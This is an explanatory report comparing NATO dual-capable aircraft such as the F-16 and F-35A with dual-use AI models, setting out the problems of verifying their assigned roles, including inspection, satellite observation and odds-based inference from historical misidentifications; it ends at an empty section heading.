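# Dual-Capable Aircraft and the Verification of AI Systems with Civilian and Military Uses

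## Dual capability, dual use and verification

A dual-capable aircraft is a military aircraft equipped and officially certified to deliver both conventional and nuclear weapons. The F-16, an American fighter, is a widely flown example. Two F-16s of the same version can be identical in every part even when war plans assign a nuclear mission to only one of them, so an observer could not tell which one it is from the airfield fence or from a satellite photograph.

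AI models can present a similar problem. Suppose a data centre runs two identical copies of a model on machines of the same make. A hospital uses one copy to summarise patient records, and a military targeting staff uses the other to sort reports on places it may strike. A government checking whether a rival was keeping a promise about military AI would have to find out what each copy was used for, and it could not tell by examining the copies themselves.

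States have decades of practice with dual-capable aircraft and very little with AI models, which is why this report compares them. People use "dual" in two senses, so some terms need defining first.

### Two senses of "dual"

Both roles of a dual-capable weapon are military. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) define dual-capable systems as platforms, including combat aircraft and missiles, designed to deliver both conventional and nuclear warheads. By their count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states operate dual-capable aircraft. Their examples of dual-capable missiles include the intermediate-range Oreshnik, which Russia has fired at Ukraine in its conventional version.

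Dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. According to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the European Union's export rules apply the term to software and technology as well as physical goods. *Definition of dual-use items*, on the Luxembourg government's information portal Guichet.lu, gives the example of a computer of a certain capacity, which can be used in ordinary technological equipment or in missiles. Such a computer is dual-use but not dual-capable, because it does not deliver conventional or nuclear warheads.

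The distinction between dual-capable and dual-use technologies affects who would be subject to controls. A single air force flies both the conventional and nuclear missions of a dual-capable aircraft, and does so from military bases. The civilian users of a dual-use technology include hospitals, universities and companies that never signed an arms agreement and may not want inspectors on their premises. Dual-use technologies also vary considerably in distinguishability (how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use) and integration (how widely and deeply the armed forces and the civilian economy use them).

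### What a general-purpose AI model is

A general-purpose AI model is dual-use software. Its developers train it on broad data, and it can then do many tasks, such as translating a letter, writing a program or describing a photograph. Training sets the model's weights, the very long list of numbers at its core.

To train a language model, the developer starts with random weights, feeds in text and has the model predict each next word or fragment of a word. After each batch of predictions, a procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the right words more likely. After trillions of predictions, the model can continue a text on almost any subject. Further training on sample answers and graded attempts trains it to answer questions and carry out instructions. Training a large model can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. People in the field call this computing power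 "compute".

A trained model's weights are stored in a file. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has the file can make exact copies with all the abilities of the original.

To run the model, an operator loads the weights into the memory of a server, usually in a data centre. The server converts each request it receives over a network into numbers, runs a long series of calculations on them using the weights, and sends back an answer piece by piece. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so two copies of the model remain identical even if one has been used for a year on discharge letters and the other on target lists.

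Users can also adapt a model. Some fine-tune it, which means training it further for a particular task at a small fraction of the original training cost. Fine-tuning changes the weights or adds new ones, so a hospital that fine-tuned its copy on medical notes would have a different file from the targeting staff's. Many users instead write standing instructions that precede every request and connect the model to their own databases and programs. The two copies in the data centre can then stay identical even though their instructions and connections differ.

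### Four questions about the same object

"Is that a nuclear aircraft?" sounds like one question, and so does "Is that a military AI?" Each of them bundles together four.

| What an outsider may want to know | For an F-16 | For an AI model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What can it do? | Whether the airframe could carry a nuclear bomb at all | Whether the weights give it the skill, such as picking out vehicles in an image |
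| What is it equipped to do? | Whether it has the nuclear wiring and certification | Whether someone has fine-tuned it for the task or connected it to the necessary data and tools |
| What is it assigned to do? | Whether plans and orders give it a nuclear mission | Whether a contract or an order puts it at the service of a hospital or a targeting staff |
| What is it doing now? | Whether it is on alert, in training or on a conventional sortie, and with which weapons | Which requests it is answering at this moment |

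Evidence on one row need not be evidence on the next, and the aircraft supply good examples at every step.

Many aircraft could carry a nuclear bomb. *Nuclear Capable Aircraft and Bombs*, a chapter in the early-1980s reference work *Nuclear Weapons Databook*, includes a US Defense Department statement that any aircraft designed for ordinary bombs could also carry a nuclear one, given the proper wiring and certification. On that view, almost every fighter-bomber in the world passes the "can do" test, so the test distinguishes few of them. Checking whether an aircraft has the necessary equipment rules out more. According to the same chapter, Belgium and the Netherlands were getting nuclear-capable F-16s, while the F-16s for Denmark and Norway would most likely not receive nuclear certification. An observer who knew only that a NATO air force flew the F-16 could not have said which group it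 belonged to.

Equipment is a weaker sign of assignment to a nuclear role than it looks. The F-35A, a newer American fighter, received operational certification for the B61-12 nuclear bomb in October 2023, but Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the certification applied only to "certain" F-35As. While only some aircraft have the nuclear configuration, a list of them helps show which ones have the nuclear mission. However, the US Air Force plans to put all of its F-35As into a nuclear-certified configuration eventually, according to The War Zone's *F-35A Is Officially Certified For Nuclear Strike*. If it does, observers will no longer be able to use the equipment to tell which F-35As have a nuclear role.

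Assignment can also change by decision alone. On 1 June 2024 the Dutch air force moved its NATO nuclear role from the F-16 to the F-35A, according to an announcement reported by the defence publisher Janes. The F-16s were physically the same the day before and the day after, and outsiders knew of the change because the Dutch made it public. Assignment also comes in degrees. In 2023 Greece and Turkey contributed aircraft to NATO's nuclear mission only in a reserve and contingency role, according to *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023).

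The widest gap may be between an aircraft's assigned role and what it is doing on a given day. During the Cold War, some NATO aircraft stood on quick reaction alert, ready to leave within minutes. According to CSDS (2024), a research centre in Brussels, a more flexible arrangement followed, under which allied fighters with a nuclear role could normally do conventional work, including operations outside NATO's area. NATO describes its dual-capable aircraft as available for nuclear roles "at various levels of readiness". Its yearly nuclear exercise, Steadfast Noon, involves fighters that can carry nuclear weapons, but no live weapons. So an aircraft may have a nuclear assignment, and may even be rehearsing a nuclear strike, with no nuclear bomb on board.

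The bombs are in American custody, stored in underground vaults. At Volkel, a Dutch air base, Kristensen and colleagues counted 32 aircraft shelters in 2023, 11 of them with vaults. Each vault can hold four bombs, for a total of 44, but they estimated that 10 to 15 were there, so the storage, like the aircraft, has more capacity than is used.

An observer who sees a live nuclear bomb under an aircraft's wing can infer that the aircraft can carry one, has the necessary equipment, and almost certainly has a nuclear assignment, but a conventional sortie is almost no evidence against a nuclear role.

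Official and expert definitions of "dual-capable" use different criteria, which can cause confusion. In the 2005 version of its dictionary of military terms, the US Department of Defense defined dual-capable aircraft as fighters "tasked and configured" for either conventional or nuclear missions, which covers both assignment and equipment. Kristensen and Korda's definition depends on what a system's designers intended it to deliver. The Dutch F-16s lost their nuclear task on 1 June 2024, so a count using the American definition would exclude them after that date, while a count based on design could still include them. Two analysts could therefore publish different totals for the same air force, each correct under the definition used.

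The AI model has the same four layers. Testing its abilities gives evidence of what it can do, and a capable general-purpose model will probably show some skill at both hospital work and targeting work. To learn what a copy is equipped for, someone has to examine its fine-tuning and the data and tools around it. Its assignment is set out in paperwork, which can be vague. A contract with a defence ministry, for example, might cover only the translation of supply manuals. Only the requests sent to the model show what it is doing now.

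Export officials already ask about assignment for many dual-use goods. According to EUR-Lex, a company that applies for an EU export authorisation has to name the end-user, the country of destination and the end-use. The company is stating what will happen to the goods in the future, and it has an interest in getting the authorisation.

### How verification works

When one state promises another to limit something, the other state wants a way to check. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties comply with an agreement. Monitoring is the gathering of that information, which instruments or human inspectors can do remotely or on site, continuously or at intervals. Judging compliance is a separate step, and two governments can disagree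 about what the same photograph proves.

A survey of arms treaties by SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, placed monitoring methods on a scale of intrusiveness, with remote sensing at one end and unlimited on-site inspection at the other. The remote methods are called national technical means, and they include a state's own satellites, sensors and other ways of watching another state from a distance. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) gives satellite imagery and sensors for radioactive particles as examples, and classes the whole category as intelligence work. A state can use these methods without permission to enter the other's territory, but they detect only what shows from outside. A satellite camera, for example, does not see through the roof of an aircraft shelter.

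On-site inspection means entering a place to examine an object or facility. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023) documents a mock inspection that researchers staged in March 2023 to work out how a team could confirm that a military site held no nuclear weapons. Inspectors can see inside buildings, which satellites cannot, but the host has to let them in, and they may see things that have nothing to do with the agreement. UNIDIR points out that access is usually reciprocal, so a state that wants deep access to others has to accept the same at home.

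Disagreement over inspectors' access can determine what a treaty covers. Mayhew and colleagues recount that the United States and the Soviet Union first discussed a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. The treaty that entered into force in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, and relied on national technical means alone for verification.

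Neither method gives certainty. In a hypothetical case, a treaty bans nuclear bombs at a base with 32 shelters, the number at Volkel, and the owner hides one bomb in a shelter. Inspectors who open eight shelters at random have a one-in-four chance of finding it. If the owner moves the bomb to a random shelter before each visit, four such visits give inspectors about a 68 per cent chance of finding it at least once. Opening all 32 shelters at once would show whether a bomb was there that day, but the owner could still bring one in by lorry the following week.

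For many purposes 68 per cent may be enough. UNIDIR notes that although a party can hardly ever be sure that all the others comply, the risk of exposure can deter cheating because a cheat can never be sure of staying hidden. Combining several imperfect sources also works better than relying on any one of them. For example, a satellite image of unusual traffic at the gate could help inspectors choose which eight doors to open. How much certainty a state should demand depends on how dangerous a violation would be and whether it would be discovered early enough to respond. Deterrence fails with a government that does not mind being caught, and the handbook also warns that a state may pass its inspections, cheat anyway and point to its clean record.

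How hard an agreement is to verify also depends on which of the four questions it addresses. If it limits the number of aircraft with nuclear wiring, inspectors can look for the wiring. A promise never to assign certain aircraft a nuclear mission is harder to check because it concerns secret plans, which a government can quickly rewrite. Verifying a promise about what a machine is doing at any given moment would require constant monitoring.

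## What makes an F-16 a nuclear aircraft

To deliver a nuclear bomb, an F-16 needs the right wiring and cockpit equipment. It also needs things that aren't part of the aircraft, such as a trained pilot, a guarded bomb store and an order from the US president. The US Air Force had to bring all of this together at Hahn, an air base in West Germany, when it gave the F-16 a nuclear role in Europe in the early 1980s.

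### Hahn, 1982

The 50th Tactical Fighter Wing at Hahn had until then flown the F-4 Phantom, an older two-seat fighter. According to *Nuclear Capable Aircraft and Bombs*, Hahn was the first American base in Europe to get F-16s, which went there to take over nuclear roles from the F-4s. Global Aviation Resource (2014), an aviation news site, adds that the wing's nuclear weapons were the B43 and B61 bombs, and that the F-16s it received in 1981 were Block 15s, the first production version capable of the nuclear mission. The wing also had conventional strike missions and helped defend West German airspace.

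The best single date for the changeover is 1982. Four F-16s flew to Hahn for tests in April 1979. The wing accepted its first F-16 on 30 December 1981, and its last F-4s left within about six months. On 22 June 1982, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation, the wing's 313th squadron passed its operational readiness inspection and became the first operationally ready F-16 squadron in the US Air Forces in Europe. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Victor Alert* (2011), a history of nuclear alert duty, also dates the start of the F-16's nuclear work to 1982.

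So 1982 is when a squadron became ready for war and F-16s in general began nuclear duties, but the aircraft had arrived earlier. The June inspection does not establish the day on which an F-16 at Hahn first stood alert with a nuclear bomb, because nuclear certification is separate from general readiness. The wing's commander did not declare its squadrons ready for both air combat and ground attack until April 1983. Someone outside the fence could have photographed F-16s at Hahn about three years before any of them had a nuclear role there.

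### From the airframe to the trained pilot

Little about the F-16's airframe indicates a nuclear role. For the fighters of its generation, according to *Nuclear Capable Aircraft and Bombs*, nuclear delivery "neither influences design nor complicates other operations". By contrast, Republic Aviation designed the earlier F-105, which entered service in the late 1950s, around a 15-foot internal bay for a nuclear bomb. As bombs shrank, designers could leave out such features. Bombs of the late 1940s weighed about 10,000 pounds and needed a heavy bomber. The Mk 7, which American fighters in Europe carried from 1952, weighed 1,680 pounds, and today's B61-12 weighs 825. A bomb of that size can hang under an ordinary fighter's wing, from the same kind of attachment point as a conventional bomb. Reports differed on whether three or five of the F-16's nine attachment points could take a nuclear bomb,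 but the usual load was one or two.

The electrical connection matters more, because the pilot has to do more than release the bomb. A nuclear-capable aircraft has what the US military calls an aircraft monitoring and control system, which lets the crew check the bomb's condition, choose how its fuze will work (for example, whether it explodes in the air or on the ground), arm it and make it safe again. The cockpit also has a nuclear consent switch or the controls for a permissive action link, a lock on the weapon. The bomb will not detonate unless the crew uses the switch or unlocks the link.

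For newer weapons, part of this equipment is software. Kristensen's *B61-12 Nuclear Bomb Integration On NATO Aircraft To Start In 2015* describes the US Air Force's plan to fit the B61-12 to Belgian, Dutch and Turkish F-16s through software upgrades, flight tests and full integration of the weapon. The Air Force expected the work on American and allied F-16s to take from 2015 to 2018.

Certification covers a particular type of aircraft carrying a particular type of bomb. In the early 1980s, for instance, safety rules barred the F-16A and F-16B from carrying the B57 nuclear bomb but allowed them to carry the B61. Design certification establishes that the aircraft and bomb work together safely, and operational certification then establishes that a given unit can carry out the nuclear mission. Hans Kristensen, who directs the nuclear information project at the Federation of American Scientists,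 wrote in a tweet quoted by The War Zone (TWZ) that once the F-35A had its design certification, units in Europe could train for operational certification, and that they could receive the bombs only after passing.

The Defense Department has said that any aircraft designed for ordinary bombs can also carry a nuclear one with the proper wiring and certification. This is reasonable as a claim about airframes, but it can easily be misread to mean that the work is quick or simple. Certifying the F-35A took more than ten years and involved 16 government and industry bodies, according to the F-35 programme office. The Air Force expected to spend over $1 billion through 2019 on integrating the B61-12 with its aircraft. Much of this time and expense reflects American standards of safety and reliability, and a government with lower standards could presumably manage something cruder in less time. The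 F-16s sold to Pakistan raised the same worry.

Pilots need their own qualification. Charles Horner, who flew nuclear-armed F-100 fighters in Europe and later commanded the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots had to drop a set number of practice bombs every six months. They also had to explain to a board how the weapon worked, talk through the mission to their assigned target and state who could release them to fly it. F-16 squadrons with a nuclear mission had to stay proficient in air combat and conventional bombing as well. Air Force inspectors tested the units too, and Hahn's wing went through three nuclear surety inspections in 1988 ("surety" is the military's word for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control). An entire wing could lose its certification because of a single mistake.

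### Who holds the bomb

Under NATO's nuclear sharing arrangement, the United States supplies the bombs and several allies supply aircraft and crews. The United States also equips the allied jets for the bombs and trains the pilots, as the Federation of American Scientists' *New Nuclear Bomb Training At Dutch Air Base* describes. US Air Force units keep custody of the weapons, so most of the European pilots who would fly nuclear missions never control a bomb in peacetime.

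The underground vaults are inside aircraft shelters, and a lift raises the bombs when ground crews need them. Opening a vault requires special consoles and software. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* that about 100 B61-12s are at six bases in five European countries, with about as many in the United States. In war, the US president would have to authorise their use. According to a 2022 NATO factsheet, it would also require approval from the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group and authorisation from the British prime minister. A Belgian F-16 with the wiring, the certification and a qualified pilot therefore still has no nuclear bomb to drop unless the United States agrees.

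Critics say the arrangement is hard to reconcile with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to receive them or control over them. Kristensen called fitting American nuclear bombs to such states' aircraft "problematic", but acknowledged that nuclear sharing was older than the treaty and that the treaty's members accepted it during the Cold War. The central defence of the practice is that the United States keeps custody of the weapons, so the allies do not control them in peacetime. The objection is stronger at the point in a war when an American crew hands over the bomb.

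### What shows from outside

The table gives a judgement of how visible each layer is. The last column assumes that the host cooperates and opens cockpits, access panels and shelters.

| Layer | From a satellite | To a visiting inspector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airframe | Visible when the aircraft is in the open | Visible |
| Monitoring and control system | Hidden | Wiring visible to a specialist who knows what to look for; software much harder to check |
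| Consent switch | Hidden | Visible from the cockpit |
| Certification | Hidden | Only in documents the host chooses to show |
| Trained crews | Hidden | Partly, through training records and interviews |
| Guarded storage | Fences, building work and loading areas visible; vaults hidden | Visible |
| The bomb | Hidden in a vault or shelter | Casing visible; instruments needed to tell a live bomb from a practice one |
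| Release authority | Hidden | Hidden, since the order does not exist until someone gives it |

Storage gives outsiders more evidence than any other layer beyond the airframe. Satellite images in *The changing nuclear landscape in Europe* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) show new double fences around some of the shelters at Ghedi, in Italy, and loading pads at several bases for the C-17A, the only American transport aircraft authorised to move the bombs. The hosts know about the satellites, and according to the Federation of American Scientists' *NATO Tactical Nuclear Weapons Exercise And Base Upgrades*, the new pads at Ghedi and at Volkel, in the Netherlands, have walls to conceal the weapons.

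Even specialists cannot always tell whether a base has nuclear bombs. In 2025, unusual flights suggested that the United States had shipped B61-12s to RAF Lakenheath, an American-run base in England. Kristensen and colleagues doubted this because the building work needed for the nuclear mission there was unfinished, and in March 2026 they still left the question open.

Observers can learn less from the aircraft than from the bases. Small fins on the fuselage distinguish nuclear-capable B-52 bombers from those the US Air Force has converted to conventional use, but an F-16's nuclear equipment, described above, is internal. American policy also forbids releasing information on which NATO partners' jets are dual-capable, a spokesman told Breaking Defense for *F-35A officially certified to carry nuclear bomb*. Allies sometimes disclose this themselves, as the Dutch did when they announced their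 change of aircraft in 2024.

### The same aircraft under different flags

In 1975, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway announced a joint programme to buy F-16s, which factories in Europe built alongside the main American plant. The Belgian and Dutch aircraft were to be nuclear-capable, while the Danish and Norwegian ones most likely were not. An observer therefore could not have worked out, even from the production programme, which of these air forces had a nuclear role.

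The same problem exists inside a single air force. Carver (2017), in *Signaling the End of Deterrence Afforded by Dual Capable Aircraft*, compiled estimates of each country's fighters and how many it dedicated to the nuclear mission. Belgium dedicated 12 of its 54 F-16s and the Netherlands 16 of its 61, about a quarter in each case, so most Belgian and Dutch F-16s were in practice ordinary fighters. Turkey had about 250 F-16s, and Carver listed none as certified. The United States had 51 F-16s and 55 F-15Es in Europe, but Carver could not say how many it dedicated to the nuclear mission.

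In the Steadfast Noon exercise, allies without a nuclear strike role send conventional aircraft to support those that have one. In October 2025 Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland all sent fighters, the first time all four had done so. Three Polish F-16s joined a year later, according to Spider's Web's *NATO ćwiczy wojnę jądrową. Polska wysłała swoje F-16* (2026), although Poland contributes only in a supporting role. So an F-16 may take part in a nuclear exercise without having a nuclear task in it.

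### Fifteen minutes to take-off

The fighters on quick reaction alert during the Cold War carried real bombs, and pilots called the duty Victor Alert. F-16s took on this duty in the 1980s at bases including Ramstein, in West Germany. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a wing of three squadrons might have two aircraft from each squadron on alert at any time, loaded with B61s. With the usual 24 aircraft per squadron, that makes six armed aircraft out of 72. The magazine also reports that crews had to show they could take off within 15 minutes of an order. They could move around the base and even eat at the officers' club, provided they could still meet that deadline. Carver mentions a time of five minutes for a small number of aircraft.

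In exercises, pilots ran to their cockpits when the alarm went, started up and copied down a targeting message from headquarters. They never taxied with the live bombs on board, and a guard or vehicle usually blocked the aircraft in its shelter to prevent this. Loaders then removed the bombs, and security forces returned them to storage. The pilots took off only after that, so the F-16s that flew the route and manoeuvres of a nuclear attack over West Germany were unarmed.

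Alert duty tied up two of a squadron's jets with their crews and guards, and pilots preferred to serve their alert shifts at weekends so as not to miss normal flying. The Databook's judgement that nuclear delivery does not complicate other operations may therefore be fair for an aircraft's equipment, but it does not fully apply to a squadron.

The alert's effect on safety was disputed well before the F-16 joined it. The alert was meant to get some aircraft away before a Soviet attack destroyed them on the ground. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, testified in 1979 that airfields supporting nuclear aircraft would be among the first Soviet targets. A Brookings Institution book had argued in 1974 that this was a reason to end the alert, because a few airfields full of loaded aircraft were "a standing invitation to pre-emption". NATO kept the alert anyway because it valued the flexibility.

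The alert ended with the Cold War. According to a NATO paper that Carver cites, the alliance lengthened its readiness times from minutes to weeks in 1995, and to months in 2002. By 2011 American pilots in Europe no longer sat alert, though their F-16s and F-15Es could have returned to it. Clapp (2026), in a research briefing for the European Parliament, reports that European allies are increasing readiness again as they bring in new bombs and aircraft.

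### The F-35A takes over

The F-35A is replacing the F-16 in the nuclear role in most of the countries concerned. It was certified to carry the B61-12 on 12 October 2023, some months before the date the United States had promised its allies. The certification does not cover the older B61 bombs, or the F-35B and F-35C, the versions for short runways and aircraft carriers.

Accounts differ on what kind of certification the F-35A received in October 2023. The F-35 programme office called it an operational certification that applied only to American F-35As at designated units. *United States nuclear weapons, 2024* (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes a technical certification that cleared the way for American units in Europe to complete their own. On either account, the certification did not make every F-35A a nuclear aircraft. The US Air Force's plan to put all its F-35As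 into the nuclear-certified configuration would not do so either, because only certain squadrons will have the qualifications, the infrastructure and access to the bombs, according to TWZ.

In June 2024, the Netherlands became the first country to declare that a new aircraft had fully taken over the nuclear role, TWZ reported. The role went to 313 Squadron at Volkel. Other countries are changing aircraft more slowly. The table uses estimates that Kristensen and colleagues published in December 2025 and March 2026.

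| Air force and base | Aircraft with the nuclear role | What comes next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belgium, Kleine Brogel | F-16 | First F-35As due at the base in 2027 |
| Netherlands, Volkel | F-35A | Handover complete |
| Germany, Büchel | Tornado | First F-35As due at the base in 2027 |
| Italy, Ghedi | Tornado | F-35A, with shelters under construction |
| United States, Aviano (Italy) | F-16 | No F-35A upgrade listed |
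| United States, Lakenheath (England) | F-15E and F-35A | Storage and security work under way |
| Turkey and Greece | F-16, for contingencies only | Turkey is not buying the F-35A for the role |

Belgium is thus the only ally that still assigns F-16s to an active nuclear strike role, and the United States does so at Aviano. Turkish F-16s could take part in a contingency, and Turkey's Incirlik air base has an estimated 20 to 30 American bombs. But Turkey does not let the United States base fighters there permanently, so in a crisis American jets would have to fly in to collect the bombs, or a transport aircraft would have to take them elsewhere.

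The October 2026 exercise in Italy broadly fits this list. Germany sent three Tornados from its nuclear wing, according to *NATO pradėjo kasmetines branduolines pratybas, kuriose dalyvauja 17 šalių pajėgos* (Lrytas, 2026). *NATO nuclear exercise exacerbates regional tensions* (Wang, 2026), published on a Chinese military news site, reported F-35As from Italy, the United States and the Netherlands. The Italian F-35As may have been preparing for their future role or flying in support, so their presence does not show that Ghedi's Tornados have given up the mission.

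In June 2025, Britain announced that it would buy at least 12 F-35As and join NATO's nuclear mission (Kroepke and Kuramitsu, 2025, *UK to Purchase F-35As and Join NATO Nuclear Mission*). The jets are to fly from RAF Marham, in eastern England, from the mid-2030s. Until then, British nuclear weapons will remain only on submarines.

### Does a dual-capable aircraft do both jobs equally well?

A dual-capable aircraft can carry both conventional and nuclear bombs, but it may be less effective in the nuclear role. *Nuclear Capable Aircraft and Bombs* quotes the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wrote in the early 1980s that most such aircraft "have not been optimized for the nuclear strike mission" and had deficiencies that limited their effectiveness in it.

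In tests, the F-16 was more accurate in nuclear bombing than the F-111, a larger aircraft that specialised in ground attack, but its range was a weakness. From West Germany, it could reach the western Soviet Union with a single nuclear bomb only if it refuelled in the air. Pilots also had to drop the bombs of the time almost directly over the target, which meant flying through its defences. With the B61 they could at least stay low, releasing it from as little as 50 feet, compared with 300 to 600 feet for the older B43. A parachute slowed the B61, and a delayed fuze gave the aircraft time to get away.

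Modern air defences have made it harder for the F-16 to deliver a nuclear bomb. Carver, a US Air Force officer writing at the Air War College, concluded in 2017 that the F-16 was unlikely to deliver a B61 successfully anywhere with serious air defences. The paper argued that NATO's dual-capable fighters no longer deterred anyone, so its judgements are one-sided, and it came out six years before the F-35A's nuclear certification. A second, less debatable limitation is that the F-16 and the Tornado cannot use the guided tail that makes the B61-12 much more accurate than earlier versions. They can carry and drop the bomb, but without the extra accuracy. The F-15E and the F-35A can use the guidance fully, and the F-35A's stealth should also help it reach the target.

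"Equally well" is therefore wrong for the F-16, though closer to the truth for the F-35A. The F-16's shortfall may not reassure an adversary much, because the B61-12 has a yield of up to 50 kilotons, more than three times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and a weapon of that size can miss by a considerable distance and still destroy an airfield.

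## What an observer can infer from a dual-capable aircraft

An F-16 taking off from Kleine Brogel may be heading for a bombing range, an air patrol or a rehearsal of a nuclear strike. Someone watching from the road would see the same aircraft in each case. This is ambiguity of intent, in which the same observable capability fits more than one purpose.

An observer may have a clear view of a dual-capable aircraft and honest information about it, and still not know what it is for. This ambiguity differs from secrecy, in which the owner hides the object, and from deception, in which the owner sends a false signal. A better camera can defeat secrecy and a second source can expose deception, but they may not resolve ambiguity.

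James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a good example in *Is It a Nuke?* (2020). In 1978, American surveillance flights photographed Soviet-built MiG-23s in Cuba. One version of the aircraft was a common export with only a conventional role, while another had a nuclear role and was flown only by Soviet forces. The versions differed in engine parts and weapon attachments that were not visible from above, so the photographs could not show which version was in Cuba. The US secretary of state raised the issue with the Soviet ambassador. In February 1979, the Cuban armed forces' magazine printed close-up pictures of the jets, and the CIA concluded that they were the conventional version.

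The Soviet Union had also used simple secrecy in Cuba in 1962, when it kept nuclear cruise missiles there in crates. Acton's best example of deception is from 1948, when the United States sent B-29 bombers to Europe during the Soviet blockade of Berlin and described them in press releases as "atomic-capable". This was true of the type, but the Air Force had not modified those particular aircraft to carry an atomic bomb.

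### A calculation with odds

Observers facing ambiguity can still learn something, and a standard rule of probability, Bayes' rule, gives the amount. It uses odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds the observer assigned to a nuclear mission before seeing the new evidence, and the posterior odds are those the observer should assign after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the aircraft has a nuclear mission, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the aircraft does not.

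Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a certain F-16 has a nuclear mission. The prior odds are 0.20 divided by 0.80, or 0.25. All the numbers in this example and in the table are invented.

| What the observer sees | Probability with a nuclear mission | Probability without one | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The aircraft takes off | 60% | 60% | 1 | 20% |
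| Activity at the bomb store | 45% | 5% | 9 | 69% |
| No activity at the bomb store | 55% | 95% | 0.58 | 13% |

The take-off is equally likely whether or not the aircraft has a nuclear mission, so the estimated probability of a nuclear mission stays at 20 per cent, even after a hundred more such take-offs. Activity at the bomb store is nine times as likely if the mission is nuclear, so seeing it raises the odds from 0.25 to 2.25, a probability of about 69 per cent. The useful evidence comes from the aircraft's surroundings, and an observer with one camera should point it at the store.

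An observer learns less from a quiet store than from a busy one. In the example, a quiet store lowers the estimate only to 13 per cent, because a base with a nuclear mission also has many quiet days. If the observer could hardly ever detect activity at the store, seeing none would barely change the estimate. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American intelligence never found a nuclear warhead in Cuba, but officials were rightly not reassured, because it had little confidence that it would find warheads if they were there.

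An aircraft's surroundings can be ambiguous too. Russia bases dual-capable aircraft and missiles in Kaliningrad, a Russian enclave on the Baltic, and has renovated a military site there whose partly buried bunkers and triple fencing look suitable for nuclear warheads. As Acton points out, Russia may be storing warheads at the site, or it may only want to be able to bring them in quickly during a crisis. The fences are therefore strong evidence that Russia has planned for nuclear weapons in Kaliningrad, but much weaker evidence that any are there today.

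### Mistakes before and after launch

An observer can mistake a conventional weapon for a nuclear one (a false positive) or a nuclear weapon for a conventional one (a false negative). Most debate about such errors has concerned a conventional missile already in flight, which the target state might answer with a nuclear strike. Acton argues that errors before launch are probably more dangerous. He uses "launch" to mean the moment a weapon sets off for its target after someone has decided to use it, so an aircraft that takes off before that decision has not yet launched.

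His main reason is that doubt before a launch can last for days or weeks, which gives leaders time for many smaller steps, such as putting forces on alert, making threats or attacking the suspect weapons with conventional weapons. Once a missile is in flight, they have minutes and essentially two choices, to wait or to retaliate. Before launch, leaders are more likely to take one of the smaller steps than to start a nuclear war outright, and the other side may then respond in kind. Errors before launch can also do harm in more places. Only the United States and Russia can order a nuclear strike before incoming warheads explode, but any nuclear-armed state can misread aircraft on its borders. North Korea appears to have done so in 2017, when it described flights by American B-1B bombers as nuclear drills. The B-1B had lost its nuclear mission in 1994, and the Air Force had since altered it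 so that it could not carry nuclear weapons.

A false positive contributed to a nuclear alert in October 1973, near the end of the Yom Kippur War. American sensors picked up radiation that seemed to come from a Soviet freighter, the *Mezhdurechensk*, and officials suspected that it was taking nuclear warheads to Egypt. The United States put its nuclear forces on alert on 24 October, partly for this reason and partly to warn Moscow against sending troops. Two days later the CIA told President Nixon that the ship was "probably" carrying warheads, but by 30 October it said only that this was possible. Tests later showed that the detector often registered radiation when there was none.

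The odds calculation shows how a poor detector limits what an observer can infer from an alarm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a detector gives an alarm for 90 per cent of ships with warheads and 30 per cent of ships without them. The likelihood ratio is 3. If the chance of warheads on board was 5 per cent beforehand, an alarm raises it to about 14 per cent, which is high enough to be worth investigating, though warheads are still unlikely.

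In 1962, American analysts failed to identify Soviet nuclear cruise missiles in Cuba, a false negative. The Soviet Union had sent two kinds of coastal cruise missile to the island, one conventional and one nuclear, with nearly identical airframes. It had also sent about 80 nuclear warheads. The analysts correctly identified conventional missiles at four sites but assumed that the missiles still in crates were also conventional. The US military then planned an invasion without knowing that the defenders could fire nuclear missiles at its ships.

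Some leaders in the same crisis were inclined to assume the worst. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that if there were nuclear warheads for the Soviet missiles in Cuba, the United States had to assume there were some for the aircraft too, including the MiG-21 fighters, though he acknowledged how little evidence there was. President Kennedy thought the MiG-21s had ordinary bombs because he doubted the Soviets would let a nuclear war begin in "that sort of half-assed way". Kennedy was right about the MiG-21s, but the worst-case assumption was correct for the Il-28 bombers.

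McNamara's reasoning is easier to defend when we compare the harm each kind of error would do. At a 20 per cent probability, it makes sense to treat an aircraft as nuclear if overlooking a nuclear one would be more than four times as bad as a false alarm, and few defence ministers would doubt that it is. The weakness of the argument is that it makes a false alarm look minor. If an alert frightens the other side into an alert of its own, as may have happened in 1973, the false alarm brings nuclear war closer.

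### Lavrov and the F-16s for Ukraine

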